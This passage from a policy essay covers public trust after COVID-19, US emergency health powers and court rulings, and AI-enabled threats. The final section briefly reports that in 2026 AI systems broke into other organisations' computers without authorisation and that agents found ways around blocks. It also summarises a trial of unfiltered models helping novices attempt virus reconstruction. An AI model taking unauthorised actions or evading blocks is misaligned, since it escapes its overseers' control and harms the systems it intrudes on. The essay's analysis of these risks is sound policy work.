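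Measured trust also depends on which scientists, and which of their qualities, a survey asks about. Among 71,922 people in 68 countries, 78% thought scientists were qualified but only 57% thought they were honest, according to the University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science*. In Britain, 63% of 4,262 adults gave scientists at least seven out of ten for trust, but only 42% had high trust in government scientists (Research Agenda's *Data* (2026)), whom the public hears from most in an emergency.

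### Trust and infections in 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared infections in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted each country's infection rate for factors its government could not readily change, such as the seasons, altitude, population density and income, then tested 28 other factors against the adjusted rates, one at a time. Because testing so many factors is likely to produce some correlations by chance, they counted a correlation as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 0.18% of the time (5% divided by 28).

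Preparedness scores and health-care capacity had no meaningful relationship with infections. Two kinds of trust did:

| Kind of trust | Share of the variation in infections it explains | Fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level |
|---|---|---|
| In other people | 16.5% | 40.3% (24.3–51.4%) |
| In government | 7.4% | 12.9% (5.7–17.8%) |
| In science | Not significant | n/a |

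The last column is valid only if trust itself causes the difference, which the study could not show. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less inequality and less corruption, and testing factors one at a time cannot separate their effects. Some trust surveys took place as late as 2021, so a government that handled the pandemic well may have gained trust as a result. The infection figures come from IHME's model, which estimates 988 infections per 1,000 people in Afghanistan and 1 per 1,000 in China. The study left about 61% of the variation between countries unexplained.

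It is also unclear how trust would have reduced infections. Both kinds of trust were associated with higher vaccination in upper-middle-income and high-income countries, which had enough vaccine for a meaningful comparison, but trust was already associated with fewer infections in the first ten months, before there were vaccines. If trust had worked mainly through vaccination, it would probably also have been associated with a lower infection fatality rate, because vaccines protected better against death than against infection, but the study found no such relationship. People reduced their movements more in less corrupt countries, according to smartphone data, but the study reports no such link for trust. People in trusting societies may have been more willing to wear masks, isolate when ill or name their contacts, but the study did not test this.

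Surveys that follow the same people over time come closer to showing cause. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) looked at unvaccinated Americans who answered two surveys in a row. Those with high trust in doctors and hospitals in the first survey had roughly two to four times the odds of getting vaccinated by the second, after adjustment for age, income and similar factors. The trust came before the vaccination, though something else could still explain both.

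### How trust changed after 2020

The American polling organisation Pew Research Center has asked since before the pandemic how much confidence people have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the latest results, from 5,111 adults in October 2025. The table shows the percentage with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence. Each party includes people who lean towards it.

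| | Jan 2019 | Apr 2020 | Nov 2020 | Dec 2021 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 86 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 73 | 77 |
| Republicans | 82 | 85 | 77 | 63 | 61 | 65 |
| Democrats | 91 | 91 | 91 | 90 | 86 | 90 |

Almost all of the lasting fall in confidence was among Republicans, and most of it had happened by the end of 2021. Overall confidence has risen a little since its low point in 2023.

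Perlis and colleagues report a much steeper fall. The share of Americans with "a lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals went from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, and it fell in every age, income and ethnic group. The survey was huge, with 443,455 people over 24 rounds, but there are three reasons not to take the drop at face value:

- It began in April 2020, when admiration for doctors was unusually high. In a separate Gallup poll, the share who rated doctors' ethics highly had jumped from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020.
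- The question changed in August 2022. Until then it asked whether doctors and hospitals would do the right thing about the coronavirus outbreak, and afterwards whether they would "do what is right" in general. When 4,001 people answered both versions, their answers were strongly correlated (0.76), but a correlation does not show that both versions produce the same average level of trust.
- Many people moved only one step down the scale. In 2023, 42% had a lot of trust and another 47% had some. Fewer than 3% had none.

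The respondents were also volunteers from commercial internet panels, although the team weighted the results to match the population.

American health agencies have lost trust more recently. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, trust in the main federal agencies fell from about 75% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 and 60–62% in February 2026. Americans had significantly more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in their leaders (SSRS, *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders*). By June, only 12% trusted the CDC's recommendations "a great deal" (Mogensen, 2026, *Americans’ trust in the CDC has plummeted since 2025, new poll finds*). The timing suggests that the decline has more to do with the new leadership that arrived in 2025 than with the pandemic.

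The pandemic first raised trust in science worldwide, but the gain later disappeared. Wellcome (2026), a British research foundation, surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries in 2025. In the 108 countries with comparable data, the share of people with at least some trust in science was 77% in 2018, 80% in 2020 and 72% in 2025, according to Eurasia Review's *Trust In Science Falls Fastest Among Those Left Behind*. Mark Henderson of Wellcome said there was no "wholesale collapse".

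The pandemic did not leave every country with less trust in science. In Germany, the share of people with strong trust in science rose from 54% in 2018 to 67% during the pandemic, and was still 60% in 2025 (Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Umfrage in über 100 Ländern*). Western and southern Europe were the only regions above their 2018 level. In Brazil, trust rose from 64% in 2018 to 74% in 2025 (Mediafax's *Situația financiară și încrederea în știință, o legătură neașteptată*), although President Jair Bolsonaro had spent much of the pandemic disparaging masks and vaccines. The United States was also above its 2018 level in Wellcome's survey, which seems to contradict Pew's findings. One possible explanation is that people can value science while doubting that scientists act in the public's interest.

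### Why some people lost trust

Critics of the health authorities can point to real errors. In February 2020 the American surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks because they did not work for ordinary people, but in April the CDC recommended face coverings for everyone. WHO announced in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne. President Biden said in July 2021 that vaccinated people would not catch the virus, although the Delta variant was already infecting many of them. Many American schools taught remotely until the spring of 2021, although most European countries had reopened theirs the previous autumn. In Britain, the prime minister's adviser Dominic Cummings drove about 260 miles during the first lockdown, and police later fined Boris Johnson for attending a gathering that broke his government's rules.

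Evidence that these events reduced trust varies widely in quality. It is best for rule-breaking by officials, because the Cummings story broke on a single day, 22 May 2020, when researchers at University College London were already surveying tens of thousands of people. Confidence in the government fell within days in England, but there was no similar fall in Scotland and Wales, where people were rating their own governments.

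Experiments provide causal evidence on misinformation and official overstatement. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine showed people in Britain and the United States either false claims or accurate information about COVID-19 vaccines. The false claims reduced the share who said they would definitely get vaccinated by about six percentage points. The study measured intentions straight after people read a few posts, so it did not measure the damage organised campaigns did over several years. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, researchers at Aarhus University found that openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not increase acceptance. Overstating what vaccines do therefore probably reduced trust, although the experiments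 did not test officials' actual statements.

There seems to be no comparable evidence for mask advice or school closures. Both plausibly did harm, but errors cannot be the whole explanation. Democrats and Republicans lived through the same reversals, yet Pew found that confidence fell by 22 points among Republicans and one point among Democrats between April 2020 and December 2021. Republican confidence had already fallen by eight points by November 2020, before anyone could overstate what the vaccines had achieved.

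This makes party politics the most likely explanation for the American pattern. Some experimental evidence supports it. In early 2021, unvaccinated Republicans who saw Republican politicians endorse the vaccines became more willing to get vaccinated than those who saw Democratic politicians endorse them. In Britain, King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026) also links trust to political identity. Wellcome's chief executive, John-Arne Røttingen, thinks politicisation probably contributed to the worldwide decline, but Gale notes in *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey* that the survey does not establish causes.

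Some distrust has little to do with the pandemic, and health authorities would still face much of it if they corrected all their pandemic errors. Strong trust in science fell by 16 points between 2020 and 2025 among people struggling financially, and by 10 points among those living comfortably. When Perlis and colleagues asked 200 Americans with little or no trust in doctors and hospitals for their reasons, 35% said that medicine puts money before patients and 27.5% mentioned poor care. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the answers. *The surprising truth about trust in science* describes the American decline as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions.

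### Routine vaccination and measles

On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the United States' measles elimination status, which it had held since 2000. The country had confirmed 5,412 cases that year by 12 November, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025. CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* reports that Bolivia and Mexico lost their status on the same day. Canada had lost its status a year earlier, and Spain and Britain had also recently lost theirs.

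The change in American vaccination looks small. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) gives coverage among kindergarten children as 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year and 92.4% in 2025–26. But for a disease this contagious, the number of unprotected people matters more than the number protected. Two doses protect about 97% of recipients, so

unprotected share = 1 − 0.97 × coverage

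The share of people susceptible to measles rises from 7.7% to 10.4%, an increase of about a third. Measles has an R0 of roughly 12 to 18. At an R0 of 15, a community with the lower coverage throughout would have an Rt of about 1.6 instead of 1.1. Some places have coverage far below the national average, and outbreaks grow faster there.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the pandemic. Early on, clinics closed and parents missed appointments, which accounts for much of the initial fall in childhood vaccination worldwide. WHO and UNICEF estimate that the share of infants who had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021, then recovered to about 85% by 2024. American coverage did not recover in the same way, which suggests refusal rather than missed appointments. The link between trust and vaccination also extends beyond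 COVID-19. In 2023, 69% of Americans with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals had taken or planned to take an influenza vaccine, compared with 46% of those with less trust.

The gap in protection against measles opened before Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became US health secretary in February 2025, though his statements may have made it harder to close. CNA links the rise in cases to falling vaccination under Kennedy, who has spread doubts about measles vaccines for years. But coverage had already fallen to 92.5% in 2024–25, among children who started school before he took office, and PAHO dates the start of the outbreak to 20 January 2025. The pandemic cannot be the only cause either, since Britain first lost its measles elimination status in 2019. The pandemic probably worsened a problem that opponents of vaccination had been creating for decades.

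### Cooperation in a second emergency

Bollyky and colleagues call trust a shared resource that lets people do together what they could not do alone. Governments rely on it in an emergency whenever they ask people to make sacrifices before they can see the benefit. An emergency response can also build trust, as the peak in 2020 shows. But adaptation requires officials to change their advice as they learn, and anyone who took the first version as certain will see the change as a mistake or a lie. The Aarhus experiments suggest that candour about uncertainty protects trust but somewhat reduces cooperation in the short run, and a minister in the middle of an emergency has a strong incentive to hide uncertainty instead.

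Losing even a minority's cooperation can decide whether an epidemic grows. Suppose a set of precautions cuts transmission by 80% if everyone follows it, and that the effect is proportional to the share a who do. With an R0 of 3,

Rt = 3 × (1 − 0.8a)

Assuming five days between one infection and the next, if 90% of people cooperate, Rt (the average number of people each case infects) is 0.84 and cases halve about every 20 days. If 75% cooperate, Rt is 1.2 and cases double about every 19 days. People who refuse precautions often spend time with each other, which makes the spread worse than in this calculation.

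Officials underestimated how much the public would cooperate with the first lockdowns. Much of that cooperation came from fear, and people who cooperate out of fear need less trust in government. People who distrust institutions also don't always refuse to cooperate. Among Americans who had less than "a lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals, 68% still said they had been vaccinated against COVID-19. A deadlier disease would frighten more people, and many who complain about the last emergency would probably cooperate in the next.

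But fear does less to make people cooperate with contact tracing, isolate when they feel well, or act before many have died, and these are the measures that stop an outbreak early. In the United States, a second emergency would also begin with lower trust than in April 2020 and a wider gap in trust between the parties, 25 points instead of six. There is less reason to expect a weaker response where trust has held, as in Germany.

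The assumption that the public will cooperate mostly held in 2020, when majorities large enough to slow the virus changed how they lived within weeks. It is weaker for repeated emergencies, because a resilience-first strategy would require this cooperation each time, and a minority's refusal can defeat measures that need nearly everyone to take part.

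## Emergency health powers and the laws that cut them back

The other half of the cooperation premise is that governments keep their emergency health powers, the legal authority to impose measures such as quarantines and school closures. In the United States, a court struck down a statewide lockdown less than two months after the country's first one began. State legislatures then cut back many of these powers, partly in response to the loss of trust.

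### Where the powers come from

American states have a general authority, known as the police power, to protect their residents' health and safety. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that fined people $5 for refusing smallpox vaccination unless they qualified for an exemption. State legislatures delegate much of this authority to governors and health departments through statutes, many of them old and broadly worded. Courts can strike down an official's order because no statute authorizes it, the official skipped a required procedure, or the order violates a constitutional right.

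*Following the Science*, a study of governors' lockdown orders, explains that the federal government's health powers are narrower and come chiefly from its authority over interstate and foreign commerce. The federal health secretary's emergency declaration in January 2020 made it easier to award grants and contracts, bring in temporary staff and relax rules on remote medical care, according to *Ending of the COVID-19 Related Public and National Health Emergency Declarations*. It did not allow him to order the public to stay at home.

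Governors therefore led the response. Governors and state agencies in all 50 states used emergency powers in 2020 (Ballotpedia's *Changes to state emergency power laws in response to the coronavirus*), and 42 governors issued stay-at-home orders within 19 days of each other. Legislatures could not have debated and passed 42 stay-at-home laws that quickly. But the emergency statutes suited short emergencies such as floods, and many governors were still relying on emergency orders a year later.

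### Four court rulings

Wisconsin was the only state where a court ended the stay-at-home order, according to *State Court Docket Watch* (2020), a publication of the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group. On 16 April 2020 Andrea Palm, who ran the state's health department, issued a new order due to last until 26 May. People who left home for a purpose she had not approved risked 30 days in jail or a $250 fine. The legislature sued, and in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020) the Wisconsin Supreme Court voted four to three to strike down everything in the order except the closure of schools.

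The court ruled that an order covering everyone in the state, including people who enter it later, is a "rule" under Wisconsin law. Palm argued that hers was not, because it responded to one temporary situation. The majority replied that the test is whom an order covers, and that she had since set her own conditions for relaxing hers, with no end date. It said she should have used the procedure for emergency rules, which lets an agency skip the usual notice and hearings but limits the rule to 150 days unless a legislative committee extends it.

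The majority also held that Palm would have exceeded her authority even if she had followed this procedure. A state statute let her department take "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases", but the court refused to read this as permission to confine everyone, forbid travel and close businesses. It accepted that a governor must act without debate when a forest fire breaks out, but reasoned that a pandemic lasts for months and that a governor's 60-day emergency declaration left ample time to make a rule properly.

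The Wisconsin Supreme Court later applied the same reasoning to an October 2020 limit on indoor gatherings. In March 2021 it also ruled that the governor could not keep declaring new 60-day emergencies over the same pandemic. In July 2025 the court, with a different majority, gave agencies more freedom by ruling that a legislative committee could not block their rules on its own. Health officials must still follow the rulemaking procedure.

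In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the U.S. Supreme Court blocked New York's attendance limits for religious services by five votes to four in November 2020, citing the constitutional right to free exercise of religion. The governor had limited services to 10 people in "red" zones and 25 in "orange" zones, while "essential" businesses in red zones, including acupuncturists and camp grounds, could admit any number of people. Because the rules treated worship more harshly than comparable activities, the state had to show that they were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The majority accepted that slowing the virus was such an interest but found the limits far too strict. Some of the churches could seat over 1,000 people, and the state could have tied attendance to the size of the building.

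By then New York's governor had moved the affected areas to a milder category, and dissenting justices thought the court should wait. The majority disagreed because he regularly changed the zones without notice. Six months earlier, the court had allowed California to limit religious services to 25% of capacity or 100 people. New York's limits were tighter, but the court had also gained a new conservative justice since the California ruling, so the law alone doesn't explain why the two rulings differed.

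In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ended a federal ban on evictions in areas with substantial or high transmission. The ban covered at least 80% of the country and between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The CDC had reasoned that evicted tenants might carry the virus across state lines. It relied on a 1944 statute that authorises regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease between states and then lists examples, including fumigation and pest extermination. The majority ruled that these examples limit the power to measures that act directly on the disease. It added that Congress must speak clearly if it wants an agency to make decisions of such economic importance.

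Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that the same statute allows quarantine, which arguably restricts people more than the ban restricted landlords, and that Congress had extended an earlier version of the ban. The result is odd for anyone planning a response, because the CDC may be able to confine a tenant but not prevent the tenant's eviction. Still, quarantine acts on infection much more directly than an eviction ban does, and the government could not name any measure that its reading of the statute would rule out.

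The last of the four rulings, *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), blocked a rule requiring employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that those workers either got vaccinated or wore masks and tested weekly. The rule would have applied to about 84 million people. The court split six to three (NAAG, *Supreme Court Report*, 2022). The federal workplace safety agency may regulate dangers at work, but the majority saw COVID-19 as a danger of daily life that people also face at home, at school and at sports events. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority considered the agency's lack of any similar past rule a "telling indication" that this one went too far. On the same day, the court allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that receive certain federal funds, which was more closely connected to the usual work of the agency that issued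 it.

In the Wisconsin, eviction and workplace cases, the judges objected mainly that no legislature had clearly granted the power. A clearer statute could restore it, subject to constitutional limits. Only the New York ruling set a limit that no ordinary statute can remove, and it still lets a state restrict worship as strictly as comparable activities. The rulings mostly returned decisions to legislatures, many of which then narrowed the powers.

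### How many states cut their powers

The number of states that cut back emergency health powers depends on which laws one counts. Kaiser Health News (2021) reviewed state legislation for laws that permanently weakened public health authority. Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) counted only limits on state officials' emergency orders. Huang Briggs, Platt and Zellers (2024), in *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority*, counted every law on emergency health authority, including laws that expanded it. NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) gives a figure for restrictions on declaring an emergency.

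| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Health News | To September 2021 | Laws permanently weakening health authority | At least 26 states |
| Center for Public Health Law Research | January 2021 to May 2022 | Limits on state officials' emergency orders | 21 states |
| Huang Briggs and colleagues | January 2021 to May 2022 | All laws on emergency health authority | 191 laws in 43 states and Washington, D.C. |
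| Huang Briggs and colleagues | May 2022 to October 2023 | All laws on emergency health authority | 42 laws in 21 states and Washington, D.C. |
| NPR | To June 2026 | New restrictions on declaring health emergencies | At least 15 laws in 11 states |

As of 2026, probably about half the states or slightly more have weakened their emergency health powers. NPR cites the Network for Public Health Law's finding that more than half of states have changed these powers, and says that many of the changes were reductions. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had already found 26 states that had weakened theirs, so most states that cut their powers seem to have done so in the first year and a half of the pandemic.

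The pace then slowed. Legislators introduced 1,531 bills between January 2021 and May 2022, but only one in eight became law. Of 196 bills in early 2023 on school vaccine requirements and on who may give vaccines, only 11 passed, and eight of those allowed more kinds of health workers to vaccinate. Huang Briggs and colleagues concluded that the trend in vaccine laws had reversed.

But there has been little sign of a general reversal. Only four of the 42 laws from 2022–23 strengthened health authority, while 12 limited it. Indiana and Oregon gave their health departments more money, which builds capacity but does not restore lost powers. Kansas, Utah and Montana added limits in 2025, according to *Policy Trends Shaping Infectious Disease Prevention in 2026*, a briefing from ASTHO, the association of state health officials.

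### What the laws do

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Time limit | Kentucky: orders restricting schools, businesses or worship lapse after 30 days unless the legislature extends them |
| Legislative veto | Ohio: the legislature can cancel a health order or end an emergency |
| Ban on a measure | Montana: local health boards cannot require vaccines or medicines as part of quarantine |
| Transfer of authority | North Dakota: elected officials must approve some of a health officer's actions |
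| Local opt-out | Kansas: a county can replace the governor's order with a weaker one |

Bans on vaccine and mask mandates were among the most common limits on emergency health powers. By September 2021, at least 17 states had banned COVID-19 vaccine mandates or proof-of-vaccination rules, or made vaccine requirements easier to avoid, and at least nine had banned or limited mask mandates (Becker's Hospital Review, *At least 26 states have limited public health powers during pandemic*).

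Ohio's Senate Bill 22 became law in March 2021, when Republican legislators overrode the veto of Republican governor Mike DeWine. A state of emergency now ends after 90 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end it after 30. The law also stops local health boards from quarantining anyone who has not been diagnosed or had direct contact with someone who has. Diagnosing a new disease usually requires a test, and in February 2020 most American public health laboratories had no working test for COVID-19. This rule would have made it very hard for a local board to quarantine a sick traveller from Wuhan at that time.

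Kentucky's legislature passed three laws in February 2021 over the veto of its Democratic governor, Andy Beshear. One imposed the 30-day limit. Another let businesses and schools stay open if they followed either federal or state guidance, whichever was less strict. The third gave legislators more control over emergency regulations. A judge suspended key parts of the laws, but the state's supreme court lifted that order on 21 August, during the Delta wave. Beshear then had to call a special session, because Kentucky's legislature cannot call one itself.

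Within 19 days of the ruling, legislators extended the emergency into January 2022 and ended the statewide mask requirement in schools. Most school districts still required masks. Supporters of such limits hope they will work roughly this way, with elected representatives keeping some measures and dropping others. But officials already had 18 months' experience with the virus, and a legislature facing an unfamiliar one might need longer.

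### The case for democratic control

Supporters of the limits can point to powers that had become open-ended. Palm could extend Wisconsin's lockdown until the state met criteria she had written. New York's governor changed his zones on at least eight dates between 21 October and 23 November 2020, and each change could determine whether a congregation was able to meet. An official can be right about the virus and still hold more power than a democracy should give one person for a year. Courts offer only partial protection, because they usually act after an order has taken effect.

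James Hodge, a public health lawyer at Arizona State University, told NPR that the new laws build accountability into some of the most restrictive health measures in the country, and that he was "fine with that". Voters have sometimes supported limits too, as in May 2021, when Pennsylvanians amended their constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration lasts 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Republicans were not alone in backing limits, since New York and New Jersey are among the 19 states on an earlier list from the Center for Public Health Law Research (2021).

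These arguments support time limits and legislative votes much better than they support bans. A legislature keeps control of an order when its approval is required after 30 days, but a permanent ban on a measure makes the decision for future legislatures before anyone knows what the next disease will be like.

### How much the limits slow a response

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of public health law at Georgetown University, says the United States is in "a much weaker position" to handle a health emergency than before COVID-19. Whether a legal limit slows the response depends on whether it applies before or after an official acts. A 30-day expiry doesn't delay the initial order. The governor can still act during the first 30 days, when action matters most because cases that double every three days grow about a thousandfold (2^10) in that time.

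When a law bans a public health measure, legislators have to meet and repeal the ban before anyone can use the measure. Even a few weeks' delay is harmful when cases are growing fast. The legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only every second year, so an outbreak could easily begin when they are not sitting. A ban also applies equally to a mild disease and to one that kills a third of its patients. Legislators would probably move faster against the deadlier disease, but they would first have to believe the warnings, which many governments failed to do in February 2020.

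Some bans will not affect the next pandemic because they are limited to COVID-19. Florida's 2023 law against vaccine requirements in schools is limited in this way, but a Tennessee law from the same year removed all vaccine requirements for home-schooled children. Officials may also have other powers they can use. Kansas no longer lets local health officers restrict gatherings, but the state's health secretary can still order isolation and quarantine. When Michigan's supreme court struck down the governor's main emergency statute in October 2020, the health department within days reissued many of the same rules under a different law.

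Officials need time to work out which powers the new laws leave them. Elizabeth Platt of Temple University told NPR that the changes will cause confusion in some states. Some officials have also become more reluctant to use the powers they still have, partly because people harassed and threatened them over COVID-19.

The warnings about future outbreaks are mostly predictions. The experts NPR interviewed explain why responses may be slower, but do not identify an outbreak that became worse because an official lacked a power. Dhaval Dave and other economists studied the weeks after the Wisconsin ruling and found no clear effect on social distancing, cases or deaths. Some cities and counties had quickly issued their own orders, and much of the public's caution was voluntary, so the result does not show that legal powers are useless earlier in an epidemic or against a less visible threat.

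A measles outbreak began in Columbus, Ohio, in November 2022, after Senate Bill 22 had taken effect. Health workers ended it in about three months, after 85 cases. The outbreak was a weak test of the law because measles is easy to diagnose and has an excellent vaccine. The law's limits would matter most against an unfamiliar disease with no test or vaccine, and the United States has not faced one on a large scale since the limits took effect.

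### New Zealand and Britain

New Zealand's first lockdown also relied on an old statute, a health act from 1956, which proved a weak legal basis. In August 2020 the High Court ruled that the order to stay at home was reasonable but had been unlawful for its first nine days. By then parliament had replaced the act as the basis for lockdowns with a dedicated law, passed on the same day as the Wisconsin ruling. The new law let ministers make orders immediately, but an order lapsed if parliament did not approve it within a set time.

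The second-phase report of New Zealand's Royal Commission on the pandemic response, published in March 2026, recommends clear pandemic legislation with safeguards. Such legislation would answer the main objection in the Wisconsin and eviction cases, that officials were stretching laws written for something else, while still letting officials act quickly.

Britain had the opposite problem from Wisconsin, as ministers had ample power and faced little scrutiny. They made England's lockdown regulations on 26 March 2020 under a 1984 act, and the House of Commons did not vote on them until 4 May. The Court of Appeal later ruled that the act's broad wording covered a lockdown. The government now plans an All Pandemic Hazards Bill alongside its wider pandemic strategy. The bill gives Parliament a chance to decide in calmer conditions which measures ministers may impose and how soon they must win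 a vote. Prompt votes would be the most useful safeguard, since deaths in the first wave peaked before the Commons voted.

### Emergency powers and ordinary law

The American record is evidence against the assumption that authorities keep the power to act, though weaker evidence than the number of laws limiting emergency powers suggests. The pandemic left about half the states with fewer legal tools for responding to a health emergency, and few have restored them. Most governors can still act in the first weeks. The most serious losses are in places where a law bans a measure outright, or requires a diagnosis or another body's approval before a health officer can act.

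A defender of resilience might welcome some of these limits. In their Knight Institute reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan object to extraordinary measures, including emergency declarations and executive orders, so resilience as they conceive it has to work through ordinary law. But they also blame America's weak policymaking partly on decades of accumulating "veto points", places where someone can stop a decision, and several of the new state laws add more of them.

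Ordinary law can still allow a fast response if legislators authorise specific, time-limited measures in advance and require a vote to extend them. South Korea did this for tests when it wrote its emergency approval procedure after MERS. Doing the same for restrictions on people's movements is politically much harder, because legislators have to grant an unpopular power when nobody needs it yet.

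## AI-enabled threats measured against the pandemic record

All the evidence so far comes from one disease. Cases at first doubled every few days, the virus mutated at random, and in most places it killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected. AI could contribute to threats that share only some of these features. A pathogen made with AI help would be the closest to COVID-19. A cyberattack that uses AI has a human adversary who can react to the defence. In well-documented cases in 2026, AI systems also broke into other organisations' computers without anyone's authorisation.

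| | COVID-19 | Pathogen made with AI help | AI-enabled cyberattack | Unauthorised action by an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Cases doubled about every three days at first | Depends on the pathogen; could be similar | Hours or days inside a network | An hour to three days in the two main cases of 2026 |
| Visibility | About five weeks from first infection to first alert | Probably similar | Attackers usually hide; ransomware announces itself | Developers keep records, but somebody has to read them |
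| Deliberate adaptation | None | By the maker before release; chance mutation afterwards | Constant | Agents have found ways around blocks |
| Existing countermeasures | No proven vaccine for 11 months | Controls on materials; masks and clean air; perhaps no vaccine | Software fixes, backups and monitoring, unevenly used | Isolation, monitoring and switching the system off |
| Severity | About 22 million excess deaths by the end of 2023 | Could be much worse | Mostly lost money, data and services so far | Minor so far; experts disagree about the worst case |

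Some of these entries have much more evidence behind them than others. No known outbreak has come from a pathogen made with AI help, so that column is based on experiments and reasoning. AI-assisted cyberattacks, however, are already common. Attackers had recently used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

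### AI help for people who want to make a pathogen

Once a virus is spreading, health services face much the same problem whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. AI matters mainly before that point, because it could let more people, including less skilled ones, start an outbreak.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this uplift, a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the way a scientist makes a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Half the participants had only the internet, while the others could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the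 filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, which is not a significant difference. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though chance could explain that gap too. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. The estimate from all the tasks combined is that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

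The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were also beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and a skilled biologist might get more out of the same models.

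The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, reports a larger effect on planning. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This is compatible with the trial, since someone can write a workable plan and still lack the practical skill to carry it out. But AISI also says that novices with access to AI succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks in its internal studies, which is harder to reconcile with the trial's result.

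Stronger models have appeared since the trial. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 evaluations from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of strong performance on tests of biological knowledge, but warn that such tests may overstate how much a model helps in a real laboratory. They also warn against treating their own result as a worst-case estimate. AI users in the trial often failed because the models gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials. Newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors, so this obstacle is likely to shrink sooner than users' lack of manual skill.

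In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical know-how, which governments can act on now without restricting AI. Besides screening orders for synthetic DNA, they suggest tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives this reply some support. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and about 94% still failed.

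A low success rate protects a society less when many groups attempt attacks. If 20 groups try independently, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Raising each group's chance to 7% increases this to 77%, while doubling the number of groups instead increases it to 87%. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones, but AI could increase the danger both by encouraging more people to try and by making each attempt more likely to work. Controls on materials counter both effects, provided that nearly all suppliers apply them, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

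The pandemic provides little evidence about how well these controls would work, because they act before an outbreak starts. It does show what would follow if they failed, which is a strong reason to invest in them.

### Bearable harm and the fatality rate

COVID-19 tested the premise of bearable harm only at a low fatality rate. A simple way to extend the test is to keep the number of infections fixed and change the share of infected people who die. Take a country of 60 million in which half the population catches the virus over two years:

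| Infection fatality rate | Deaths | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (about COVID-19's before vaccines) | 210,000 | 0.35% |
| 3% | 900,000 | 1.5% |
| 10% (SARS, among known patients) | 3 million | 5% |
| 33% (MERS, among known patients) | 10 million | 17% |

The top row is close to Britain's actual toll of more than 225,000. At 10%, the country would lose a larger share of its people than the world lost to influenza in 1918 on most estimates. (The rates for SARS and MERS are probably too high as infection fatality rates, because doctors miss mild cases.)

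The assumption of fixed infections is unrealistic, because people would take far more care to avoid a deadlier virus. In the feedback model, in which caution follows deaths, daily deaths settle at a level that does not depend on the fatality rate. If a virus is ten times as deadly, deaths become alarming when a tenth as many people have caught it, which is ten days sooner if infections double every three days. On this model, two viruses that differed only in their fatality rate would kill about the same number of people, because the deadlier one would infect fewer.

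That is too optimistic for very deadly viruses, because it ignores the contacts that essential work requires. In 2020 most hospital, power and food workers kept going to work, and a healthy 40-year-old's risk of dying was far below the average. If one infected worker in ten died, whatever their age, many would stay at home, and people would begin to die from shortages as well as from the disease. Good masks for essential workers would therefore matter much more against such a virus than they did against COVID-19.

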